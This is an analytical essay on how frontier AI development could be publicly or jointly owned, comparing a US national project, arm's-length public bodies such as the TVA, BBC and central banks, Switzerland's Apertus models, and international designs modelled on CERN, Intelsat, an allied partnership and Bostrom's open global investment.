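Governments have an advantage in security, but their record isn't perfect. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that RAND, an American research institute, found that without government help it may be impossible to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would need, goes much further and claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. The public can't check that claim, but in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit Chinese firms.

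The Manhattan Project had armed guards, censored mail and isolated sites. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, still passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949. In 2015 the American government discovered that hackers, probably Chinese, had stolen the records of about 22 million people from its personnel office, including files from background checks for security clearances.

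RAND's finding supports government help more than government ownership. The intelligence agencies could vet a private company's staff and guard its buildings, much as they protect secrets at aircraft makers. A merger would add one benefit, because a single site is easier to defend than five, but it would also let a single successful spy take everything.

### Judging what is safe

Public ownership removes the need to please investors, but a government that badly wants a technology can become as biased as any company. For example, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, control of America's atomic programme from 1947, and in 1954 told it both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to regulate that industry's safety.

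The two jobs conflicted whenever a safety problem threatened the industry's growth. In tests on a small model reactor around 1970, the emergency cooling water failed to reach the core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted its cooling rules were strict enough. By then, critics had also attacked the commission over radiation limits and the siting of power plants. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

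A government AI project would have a stronger form of the same conflict, because it would be judging its own AI systems, while the Atomic Energy Commission judged reactors that other people built and ran.

The American navy's reactor programme is an important counterexample. One office has designed the navy's reactors and overseen their safety since the 1950s, and the navy reports no reactor accident in that time. The office's founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, was very demanding and ran it for three decades, and its directors now serve eight-year terms. It also works with a technology that engineers understand well, and the crews live a few metres from the reactors. AI developers have neither advantage, because nobody fully understands how frontier models work and most of the people at risk are strangers to them.

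### Surviving an election

A project lasting several years would have to survive at least one presidential election. Apollo survived, landing astronauts on the Moon under Richard Nixon eight years after John Kennedy announced the goal. But Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion on it.

American AI policy has changed quickly. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies to share safety test results for their largest models with the government, and Donald Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Later that year a budget dispute shut down much of the government for 43 days, and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons sent home about 1,400 employees. A government AI project could be interrupted in the same way while its models were still running.

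Founder-controlled companies are steadier than governments. Mark Zuckerberg doesn't have to win an election to finish a project at Meta. But this steadiness is an advantage only if he is right, and voters who dislike a government's project can at least replace the government.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. She asks how it could reduce the danger if it did, and proposes seven features:

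1. Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. An emergency channel carries urgent warnings to the president. Staff who disagree with a decision can take it to a panel through a representative, without giving their names.
2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, and longer pauses need approval from more senior people. The president can order a halt too. Before each major stage, the team must present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe.
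3. A civilian board of technical experts, with powers from Congress, votes on whether each stage may go ahead. Risky steps need more than a simple majority. The board rules on technical safety and leaves strategy to others.
4. An audit team checks whether the project follows its own rules. A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division tracks foreign progress and plans for crises such as theft of the weights, a threat of war or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
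6. A separate project, perhaps at a national laboratory, develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
7. The board approves a plan for using AI to do AI research, including a limit on how much the work may speed up. If research went 30 times faster, she reasons, people might need 30 times as many hours to oversee it.

The emergency channel has an encouraging precedent. In 1959 the American government set up a system for urgent intelligence, and within a year warnings were reaching the White House in less than an hour, down from nine and a half hours.

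The evidence behind the list as a whole is thin. Hastings-Woodhouse says that interviews with experts in AI safety and governance informed it, but she doesn't report how many experts she interviewed, how she chose them or what she asked. Readers therefore can't tell whether most of the experts support, say, letting junior staff stop a training run, and have to judge the features by her reasoning and precedents.

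Some of the precedents are weaker than they look. She bases the board's binding powers partly on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, who said he had received no reason. Board members who vote to stop a president's most important project can't count on keeping their seats.

She concludes that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to stop and wait for better science. She openly accepts this, but a government that had merged its whole AI industry to beat China would find it very hard to do so.

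Most of these features don't depend on who owns the laboratory. Congress could require private developers to report dangerous abilities, get a public board's approval before each stage, and let staff halt training. She argues that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor would ignore it, but an enforceable statute could do that too.

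### Does a merger end the race?

A merger would end the race between the companies that joined it. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading American laboratory is two months ahead of the next one and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. It could pause for only two months before being overtaken, but if it merged with its American rivals, the combined project could pause for eight.

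China might respond to the merger with an emergency programme of its own. If that halved America's lead, the project could still pause for four months, twice as long as the company could have. The merger would leave America with less time for caution only if the lead fell below two months, for example because spies stole the weights. Thierer would add that the lead comes from competition between companies, so merging them would shrink it even if China did nothing.

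But a government project with an eight-month lead might not use it. The 2024 commission wanted a programme for "racing to" AGI, and officials with that instruction would probably try to protect the lead. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both an American national project and light regulation of private companies. They rate the risk of war as high under the project but medium under light regulation, and list an arms race among the project's drawbacks. Their ratings assume a project that aims at American dominance, so one with a mandate to go slowly might be rated less risky.

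The Manhattan Project's scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany had largely given up trying to build one. By late 1944 American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet the project continued at full speed. Hastings-Woodhouse uses this history to argue that the people who assess China's progress should be separate from the people building AGI, who would have a reason to exaggerate that progress. After the war, the bomb helped start a real race with the Soviet Union, which no American agency could end by itself.

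A single project could make an international agreement easier, because one government would speak for all American development and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. But other countries might see it as a weapons programme from the start and be less willing to negotiate. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger. China may already regard America's AI companies as part of the state, in which case merging them would change its view less than it seems.

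### Would the same engineers act differently?

A government project would have to employ many of the people who build frontier AI now. Working in a public laboratory wouldn't have helped OpenAI's engineers understand the strange traffic from their agents in May 2026. But moving to one would take away their company shares and product deadlines, which are both reasons to ignore a warning.

Removing the profit motive would leave other motives in place. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, said in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience, after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Nobody there was going to get rich from the bomb, but curiosity, loyalty to colleagues and fear of the next enemy were enough to keep the others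 at work.

Secrecy would also make dissent harder. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, but Truman never saw it, and the Army kept it secret for years. By contrast, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he could say publicly that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." An engineer who publicly raised the same worry about a classified project might go to prison.

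Hastings-Woodhouse would give such engineers legal protection. Existing law covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover reporting to an inspector or to Congress, but probably not telling the public, as Coxon did.

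## What would a public body at arm's length from government look like?

A public body would be publicly owned, like a government AI laboratory, but would follow its founding law instead of a president's orders. Many countries already run broadcasters and central banks this way.

### How it would differ from an agency

Suppose Congress set up a public AI developer. Its founding law would define its purposes, such as building models for hospitals, schools and researchers to use, and studying how such models go wrong. The board would follow that law, whereas the head of an agency follows the president's priorities within the law, and those priorities can change suddenly after an election. If a president asked the developer for a system to track political opponents, the board could refuse, and a court could stop it from agreeing.

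The body would need money that doesn't depend on a yearly budget vote. It could charge for its services, receive a fixed share of a tax, or draw income from an endowment.

Board members would serve fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for serious misconduct. The length of the terms matters more than the size of the board. If terms last T years and end at regular intervals, a president fills 4/T of the seats in four years, which is less than half only if T is more than eight. A one-term president would choose four-fifths of the board if terms lasted five years, and two-sevenths if they lasted fourteen.

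The body would publish its main decisions and the reasons for them, such as why it released a model despite a worrying test result, but would leave out details that would help an attacker. Courts could check whether it had obeyed its statute. Legislators could question the board, audit the accounts and change the law.

### Building, buying or lending

The simplest way to create such a body is to start small, by hiring a team and renting or buying chips. The body would take years to catch up with the leading companies, and might never do so.

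Buying an existing developer would immediately provide a trained team and working models. Public bodies have taken over from private companies before. In 1927 the BBC replaced a private company owned by radio manufacturers, and in 1939 the Tennessee Valley Authority and a group of cities bought Tennessee's main private electricity company for about $79 million. But a leading AI developer would cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Its researchers could also leave for a competitor the next day, whereas an electricity company's dams and power lines stay with the buyer.

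A public body could also run data centres and lend computing time to universities, small companies and public agencies, without training any models itself. It could make safety tests a condition of using its chips, but this would give it no power over developers that have their own chips.

### Lessons from a power company, a broadcaster and central banks

| | Tennessee Valley Authority | BBC | Federal Reserve |
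|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | Electricity sales | A licence fee paid by households | Interest on the securities it holds |
| Who chooses the board | The president, with the Senate's approval | Ministers choose the chair and four others; the BBC fills the other nine seats | The president, with the Senate's approval |
| Length of protection | Five-year terms | A charter that usually lasts about ten years | Fourteen-year terms |

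Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods and bring cheap electricity to a poor region. It now supplies about 10 million people. Since 1959 its power business has paid for itself through sales and bonds, so it can keep operating during a budget dispute in Washington. But in 2025 Donald Trump dismissed three of its directors, and for months the board had too few members to take major new decisions. A public AI body could also keep itself running by earning its own money, but that wouldn't protect its directors from dismissal.

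The BBC has stronger legal protection against orders about its programmes, but ministers set its licence fee. In 2015 the government pressed the BBC to take over the cost of free licences for people over 75, and in 2022 it froze the fee for two years, during which prices rose by more than a tenth. Appointments have caused trouble too. Richard Sharp, whom the government chose as chair while Boris Johnson was prime minister, resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he hadn't disclosed his part in events around a loan guarantee for Johnson. The main lesson for an AI body is that its income should follow a formula ministers can't easily change, because a government that can't tell a public body what to do can still shrink it by limiting its income.

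The best evidence for independence comes from central banks. Governments are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation for later, much as an AI developer might release a model now and deal with the harm afterwards. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without clearly slower growth or higher unemployment. This is a correlation, and countries that dislike inflation may be more likely to make their central banks independent.

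Voters can tolerate an independent central bank partly because they can see whether it is doing its job. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 percent, and the bank's governor must write a public letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. An independent AI body should also have a narrow purpose that outsiders can measure, but nobody has an equivalent number for safe AI. A public developer could have narrower duties, such as giving outside testers access to every model a set time before release, but its board would still make the hardest judgments without a clear target.

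An American body might also lack the Federal Reserve's protection against presidential dismissals. In May 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two federal labour boards while their lawsuits continued, although Congress had limited the reasons for dismissing them. When he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, that August, the courts let her stay in office while she challenged the decision. The Supreme Court had distinguished the Fed as "uniquely structured" in the May case, so a new AI agency couldn't count on the same treatment.

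### What Switzerland built

Apertus is a family of language models built by two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released the first versions in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). The universities have considerable independence from the Swiss government, so the project is a reasonable small-scale test of public AI development at arm's length from government.

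Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that a core team of 17 people from the two universities worked with dozens of other contributors. They trained the larger model on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in Alps, a public supercomputer, and the main run took about 6 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that run would have cost $12 million to $18 million, before salaries, experiments and failed runs.

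A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in a training run as six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. For the larger model this gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations, close to the team's own figure of 6.74 × 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Apertus therefore used roughly a third as much computation as GPT-4 and about a seventieth as much as Grok 4.

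The team used only openly available data in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it not in English. If a website's owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, the team also removed that site's pages from data collected earlier. During training, it left some tokens out of what the model had to predict, which makes it much harder for the model to memorise and repeat whole passages. The team published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the models and the scripts for rebuilding the data, so outsiders can check nearly every step. No leading American developer publishes anything comparable for its best models.

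But Apertus was far behind in ability. On a broad test of knowledge, its larger model scored 69.6 percent, against 87.5 for a Meta model of the same size that was nine months older. On a set of competition mathematics problems it scored 30.8 percent, about half the Meta model's result. On four-choice graduate-level science questions it scored 30.6 percent, when guessing would get 25. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported about 86 percent for GPT-5 on a harder selection of the same questions. The testing methods differed, but not enough to explain a gap that large. Part of the gap in mathematics and coding arose because the Swiss team hadn't yet used the reinforcement learning that improves these skills in other models.

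The team also didn't try to make Apertus resist attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, because anyone who has the weights can remove such protections. Its manual tests found nothing that it thought justified delaying the release. This approach is reasonable for a fairly weak model, but it would be dangerous for a frontier model able to attack power grids, because nobody can recall published weights.

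On 24 July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and speech. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the new version handles four times as much text at once and can reason through a problem before answering. CSCS (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, as saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

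The company Artificialy adapted the smaller Apertus model for the canton of Ticino, which uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. A news outlet in Basel uses an Apertus tool to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr* counts more than four million downloads and at least 70 outside deployments, but downloads are weak evidence of regular use. Some early users called the first version unusable, and the article finds that weaknesses on important tasks still hold Apertus back. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, admits it is still unclear how much practical benefit the model brings.

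### Public computing programmes

Most other public efforts lend computing power and leave the model-building to their users.

| Programme | What it offers | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Computing time, data and models for researchers | A pilot since January 2024; in 2025 the National Science Foundation sought an operator for a permanent centre |
| Genesis Mission (US) | A shared platform linking the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data | Trump ordered it in November 2025 |
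| CalCompute (California) | A planned public cloud for researchers and others | A 2025 law asks for a design by January 2027, if the legislature provides money |
| AI factories (EU) | Supercomputers and expert help for researchers and start-ups | The EU had chosen 19 sites by October 2025 |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | Up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each | A €20 billion plan from 2025 that relies on private investors as well |

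These programmes are less public than they sound. The American research resource relies partly on computing power that companies donate. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, so a president can redirect it. California's legislature has set a goal and a planning process, but the programme does not yet have a working data centre.

The European gigafactories would have enough chips for very large training runs. But private investors will expect a return, and if many users share the chips, each project may get too few to train a frontier model.

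### The argument over public AI

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) made an early and detailed American case for public AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They want the government to own and run data centres, build models and hire the staff to do both. They also want it to regulate private AI companies like utilities. Chip makers, cloud providers and model developers would have to be separate companies, just as the law once kept railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried. Each would have to serve all customers on equal terms.

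They argue that public developers would innovate where profit gives companies little reason to, for example in AI safety research or services for veterans. A government with its own models would also depend less on a few executives. Their example is Elon Musk, whose satellite company controlled an important communications link in the war in Ukraine. They also argue that in-house experts could tell when a contractor was overcharging. If a system turned out to be extremely dangerous, they would rather have officials discover this in a secure public facility than have a company discover it.

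In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure and used to work on government supercomputers, says the biggest mistake in Sitaraman and Pascal's paper is about staffing. They expect "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he says there is no such thing in AI. He thinks the government would need to offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that suits very ambitious people, and that money alone wouldn't provide the last two.

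Apertus is partial evidence against his objection, since a small university team did train a large model. But the model was well behind the frontier, where competition for staff is fiercest, so the objection still holds for the kind of developer he had in mind.

He also doubts that public supercomputers are reliable enough. He would love to see a leading government machine finish training a trillion-parameter model, instead of running it for a few steps and publishing a paper. The Swiss finished training a model a fourteenth of that size on one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. They had to fix slow storage, a faulty chip driver and a bug that crashed whole machines, and they saved their progress every 250 steps because something failed every few hours. Their experience suggests that a public centre can solve these problems, though there would be many more at frontier scale.

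Lockwood's objection about cost is harder to answer. He calls building a parallel frontier effort "really expensive, even by government standards", and Sitaraman and Pascal don't say what their proposal would cost. They answer that public AI would complement private AI, and point to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Lockwood replies that the government succeeded at things nobody could sell, like Moon landings, whereas AI companies already have every reason to invest.

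Lockwood also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. That is a serious problem for an agency, but a body with its own income, like the TVA, could keep working. The two sides pay little attention to this difference. Sitaraman and Pascal say that political appointees who manage risks to the president would hold public developers to account, along with Congress and the press. Those appointees would make the developer more responsive to an elected leader but less independent.

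Some of Lockwood's objections are weaker now than when he made them. He asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product from the government over a political difference. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to allow two military uses of Claude comes close, although the company offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. He also wrote that the AI industry "is not this carefree and reckless", which is harder to believe after the attack on Hugging Face. His best suggestion is to build on existing partnerships, such as the Energy Department's with the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

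Newer work has moved away from a single design. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) sort programmes in nine countries into four types: outsourcing to companies, collaboration between institutions, a merging of state and corporate power, and true public options. Their colleague Joel Dodge proposes using the Defense Production Act to create a public cloud. That could be quick, but the cloud would not be independent, because it would depend on a president's emergency powers.

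In September 2026, Italy's Five Star Movement called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from big technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the party confuses state control with keeping data and technology under Italian rules, which private Italian companies could also do.

Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, prefer independent regulators to public developers. Writing in the newspaper Delo, they point out that people expect a medicines agency to check whether the pharmaceutical industry's drugs are safe and work, not to invent better ones. They also warn against confusing a government's shares in a company with public ownership, because whichever government is in power controls the shares. Their proposal would avoid the cost of building models, but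 a regulator that never builds any may struggle to keep up with the developers it checks.

### How a public body could fail

A public developer could fall behind even if its funding never fell. Suppose it starts with the $10 billion a year it needs to keep up with the leading companies. Its funding then grows by 3 percent a year, while the cost of keeping up doubles each year. After five years it would receive $11.6 billion a year and need $320 billion. Users would gradually leave, and legislators would have less reason to keep paying. The Swiss avoid this problem because they don't try to match the leading companies.

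The body's staff could also end up controlling it. A board that depends on a few hundred researchers may let them work on whatever interests them, or feel unable to stop a project they love. OpenAI's board discovered how much power employees have when it dismissed Sam Altman. Public ownership wouldn't remove that power, and pay limits could make it harder to replace anyone who left.

Suppliers could gain influence too. Apertus depends on Nvidia's chips, as most private developers do. A public computing programme that accepts donated capacity from the largest AI companies may hesitate to publish research that embarrasses them. Publishing every supply contract and buying from at least two companies would help, although using two kinds of chip makes the engineering harder.

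The opposite danger is a body so independent that nobody can correct its mistakes. The TVA shows how courts and legislators can share the job of correcting them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the TVA couldn't finish a dam that would have wiped out an endangered fish, and the following year Congress changed the law so that the dam could be completed. Whether or not Congress was right, people outside the TVA settled the question in public.

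In Britain, the Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but the orders lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. A similar rule could let the government order an AI body to pause a model for a month, but never to release one or use one for a particular purpose. A government might still abuse this power to pause a chatbot that criticised it, so a longer pause should need the legislature's consent.

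### A public alternative or control of the frontier?

Public AI projects have so far produced alternatives to private models. With Apertus, a Swiss canton can translate confidential papers without relying on a private AI provider, and researchers can examine the model's inner workings. These uses can make a public alternative worth having even if it never reaches the frontier, but Apertus has no effect on what OpenAI and Anthropic train or when they release their models.

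A public alternative can put some pressure on companies. Franklin Roosevelt wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to be a "yardstick" for judging whether private utilities charged too much. The comparison made sense because the TVA's electricity was as good as a private utility's. But a customer who needs the most capable AI system can't switch to a weaker public one. The pressure would therefore be strongest on simple tasks such as translation and weakest at the frontier, where the danger is greatest.

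To control the frontier, a public body would have to build the most capable systems itself or have the legal power to stop others from building them. It would also have to keep its weights secret, giving up the openness that makes Apertus easy to check. Neither the TVA nor the BBC has that kind of control, since the TVA has only ever supplied one region of the United States and the BBC has competed with commercial television since 1955. Central banks come closer because they issue a country's official money. But they have decades of experience and an inflation figure that everyone can see, while a public body in charge of frontier AI would start without that experience or a comparable measure.

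## Could several countries own frontier AI together?

A public body in charge of American frontier AI would follow American law, but only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. Everyone else would share the danger and have no say. Proposals for joint ownership mostly follow one of four models: CERN, the European physics laboratory; Intelsat, which ran a worldwide satellite network; a partnership between the United States and its allies; and a company whose shares people and governments anywhere can buy. Applied to frontier AI, they would work roughly like this:

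| | CERN model | Intelsat model | Allied partnership | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States that join | A few founding states, then others | The US, allied democracies and companies | Anyone who can buy shares |
| Money | Dues based on national income | Investment that earns a return | Governments and companies share the cost | Private and state investors |
| Votes | One per state | In proportion to use or investment | The US decides and consults the others | Depend on the class of share |
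| Location | A shared site in a host country | Half in the US, half in other founding states | The US | Mostly the company's home country, with some data centres abroad |
| Access to the technology | Members share the results | Members, and others on restricted terms | An online service or licensed copies of the weights | Customers, unless the home government restricts sales |

### A laboratory like CERN

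European governments founded CERN near Geneva in 1954, when particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and small countries. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that CERN grew in steps because its members decided on each new machine separately. The members of a joint AI laboratory could likewise wait to see what one generation of chips produced before paying for the next.

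CERN's members lose little when a physicist takes home what she learned, because CERN publishes its results and its founding treaty keeps it out of military work. But a researcher who left a joint AI laboratory with the model's weights could give another country the whole system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that a laboratory with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could prevent this. Belfield thinks a joint US-China project is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of the risk of theft.

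CERN's voting rule would also discourage the United States, the country that matters most, from joining. If it joined with eight rich allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain, and all nine contributed in proportion to national income, it would pay about 60 percent of the bill and have one vote in nine.

Other countries could go ahead without it. Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that a group of "bridge powers" outside the United States and China could build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty. According to the Paris Peace Forum's 2025 summary of the blueprint, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, while the European Union has half of the remainder. The bridge powers are stronger in research talent. *Can mid-sized economies come together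 to build frontier AI?*, an article about the same proposal, says that most of the world's top researchers come from outside the two leading countries.

Whether the effort would be worth the money depends on how countries expect the United States to behave. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht says critics of such projects, including himself, have hoped that the United States would stay reliable enough to deal with, or that a model slightly behind the frontier would be good enough. He thinks the evidence increasingly goes against these hopes.

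### How Intelsat worked

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person in space, and two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. They suggested landing on the Moon and building a worldwide network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that works on the arrival of advanced AI, describes what followed.

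The telephone company AT&T already planned to launch its own satellites, but officials expected it to serve mainly rich countries, and Kennedy's government wanted to win over poor ones. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, to set up a satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries formed Intelsat to own the system.

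Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical data. They also had the right to own the ground stations on their territory. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls also counted, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent.

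But the United States couldn't decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5 percent between them, so they could then help the Americans pass a decision that the Europeans opposed. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

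Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The Europeans had accepted American dominance in the 1964 agreement on condition that it was temporary and would be renegotiated later, when they expected to be in a stronger position. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and limited each country to 40 percent of the votes. COMSAT gave up managing Intelsat by 1979.

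Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took away much of Intelsat's business. Its rules prevented it from charging poor countries more than rich ones, so competition in rich countries pushed its prices down everywhere. After the Cold War the United States also had less reason to use satellites to win other countries' goodwill, and in 2001 the members privatised the organisation.

### An Intelsat for AGI

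Forethought concludes from this history that countries can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value, and that the leading country may gain more by sharing it than by going alone. It recommends starting with a few members and a temporary agreement, and giving the United States most of the votes but requiring larger majorities for major decisions. Forethought doesn't claim in the study that an international AGI project is a good idea overall.

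It acknowledges that AGI would have far more important military uses than satellites, which would make sharing harder. But America needs its allies more this time, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines for making them come from the Netherlands.

The host's incentives would also differ. America's aim in the 1960s was to win friends, so shutting its partners out would have been self-defeating, but a country that led in AGI might gain enormously by doing so. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that countries can agree on unequal votes, but it provides little evidence about whether a powerful host would resist the temptation to exclude its partners.

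*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that Forethought describes as unfinished, turns the same model into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan wouldn't be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join later. The project would hire one or more existing developers to develop AGI. Members would need its approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about twice what xAI used for Grok 4. This would give the project a near-monopoly and some of the dangers of a world government.

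The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 percent, and other countries or companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

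The numbers may give the allies less power than they seem to, because companies that bought shares would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would vote, and America's part of those would be

52/77 ≈ 67.5 percent

The United States could then reach two-thirds alone. The allies would have to rely on the second condition, the consent of six of the nine founders, but the draft treaty's text leaves that condition out.

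### A partnership led by America

Belfield expects the United States to want more control than Intelsat's rules would give it. He concludes that deciding by consensus, by one vote per country or by votes weighted by money would each risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. In the partnership he thinks most likely, the United States makes the decisions after informing or consulting its allies, which can object or leave.

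His main comparison is the F-35 fighter, which America developed with allies and private contractors. Countries that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access. He notes that the programme became notorious for delays and rising costs.

The partnership would start with a pilot project. Governments and companies would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, install them in the United States under the protection of American security agencies, and train one frontier model. If the pilot succeeded, they would build a larger data centre for the next model. Eventually chipmakers might sell their best chips first, or only, to the partnership, so private developers would have to join it or work on smaller models.

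Belfield ranks this design against a purely private project and a purely American government one. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second to the government project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments. He argues that allies could share the cost and supply chips, researchers and electricity. They would also expect explanations, which would make it harder for a single leader to do something reckless in secret.

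The cost argument has weakened since 2024, when Belfield wrote that a company would be "betting the company" by spending hundreds of billions of dollars on one data centre and training run. By 2026, four American companies together were planning capital spending on that scale in a single year. Allies' chips and machines are still a strong reason to include them.

Allies would have the most influence before the project had what it needed from them. A Dutch threat to withhold chipmaking machines would be serious while America was still building data centres. Once America had the chips and a very capable model, an ally that left in protest might lose more than America did.

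#### How excluded countries would see it

Belfield would keep China out of the partnership because of the risk of espionage, and he accepts that China might feel threatened. But he expects an allied project to frighten China less than a purely American one, because an American president would struggle to secretly persuade several allies to join a surprise attack. The partnership could also show China edited versions of its safety tests, and perhaps allow inspections.

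*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. A country can't measure a rival's AI capabilities as easily as it can count the rival's missiles, so both sides may misjudge who is ahead. If leaders fear that a rival will soon be able to destroy their nuclear weapons, they may be quicker to attack in a crisis, even if the fear is mistaken.

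They also argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an alliance formed to get far ahead could prompt China to start racing. Belfield counts a clear lead as a safety benefit because it leaves time for testing, but a clear lead would also alarm China most.

China has proposed an international body that any sovereign state could join. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts this open membership with Western groups that expect members to share political values. But the organisation would promote cooperation and wouldn't own a frontier developer, so it wouldn't give excluded countries a share in one.

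### Shares for the whole world

Bostrom would let rivals buy into the leading companies. His "open global investment" model has five elements:

1. One or more companies develop AGI, and investors from all over the world can buy their shares.
2. Laws, treaties and the companies' own structures make it hard for a government to seize them.
3. The companies have stronger internal oversight than ordinary corporations.
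4. The home government regulates the companies, and may become a partner in them.
5. Countries add whatever international agreements they can reach.

In his main example, a single American company called AGI Corp sells shares to individuals, pension funds and governments, including America's rivals. A limit of perhaps 20 percent per country would stop any one country from dominating. The US government could help the company absorb its competitors, though the arrangement also works with several companies.

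A Chinese investor who expects to profit from AGI Corp has less reason to sabotage it, and an American senator with shares in it has less reason to vote to nationalize it. Bostrom thinks this might make America's rivals somewhat less desperate to win the AI race, though he doesn't expect it to persuade them to abandon their own projects at present.

His case for the design depends heavily on timing. Countries might need years to negotiate a treaty, raise public money and build an untested organisation. Companies with researchers and data centres already exist, investors know how shares work, and courts have long protected them. If AGI is only a few years away, a government could adopt his design by encouraging wider investment and promising to respect it.

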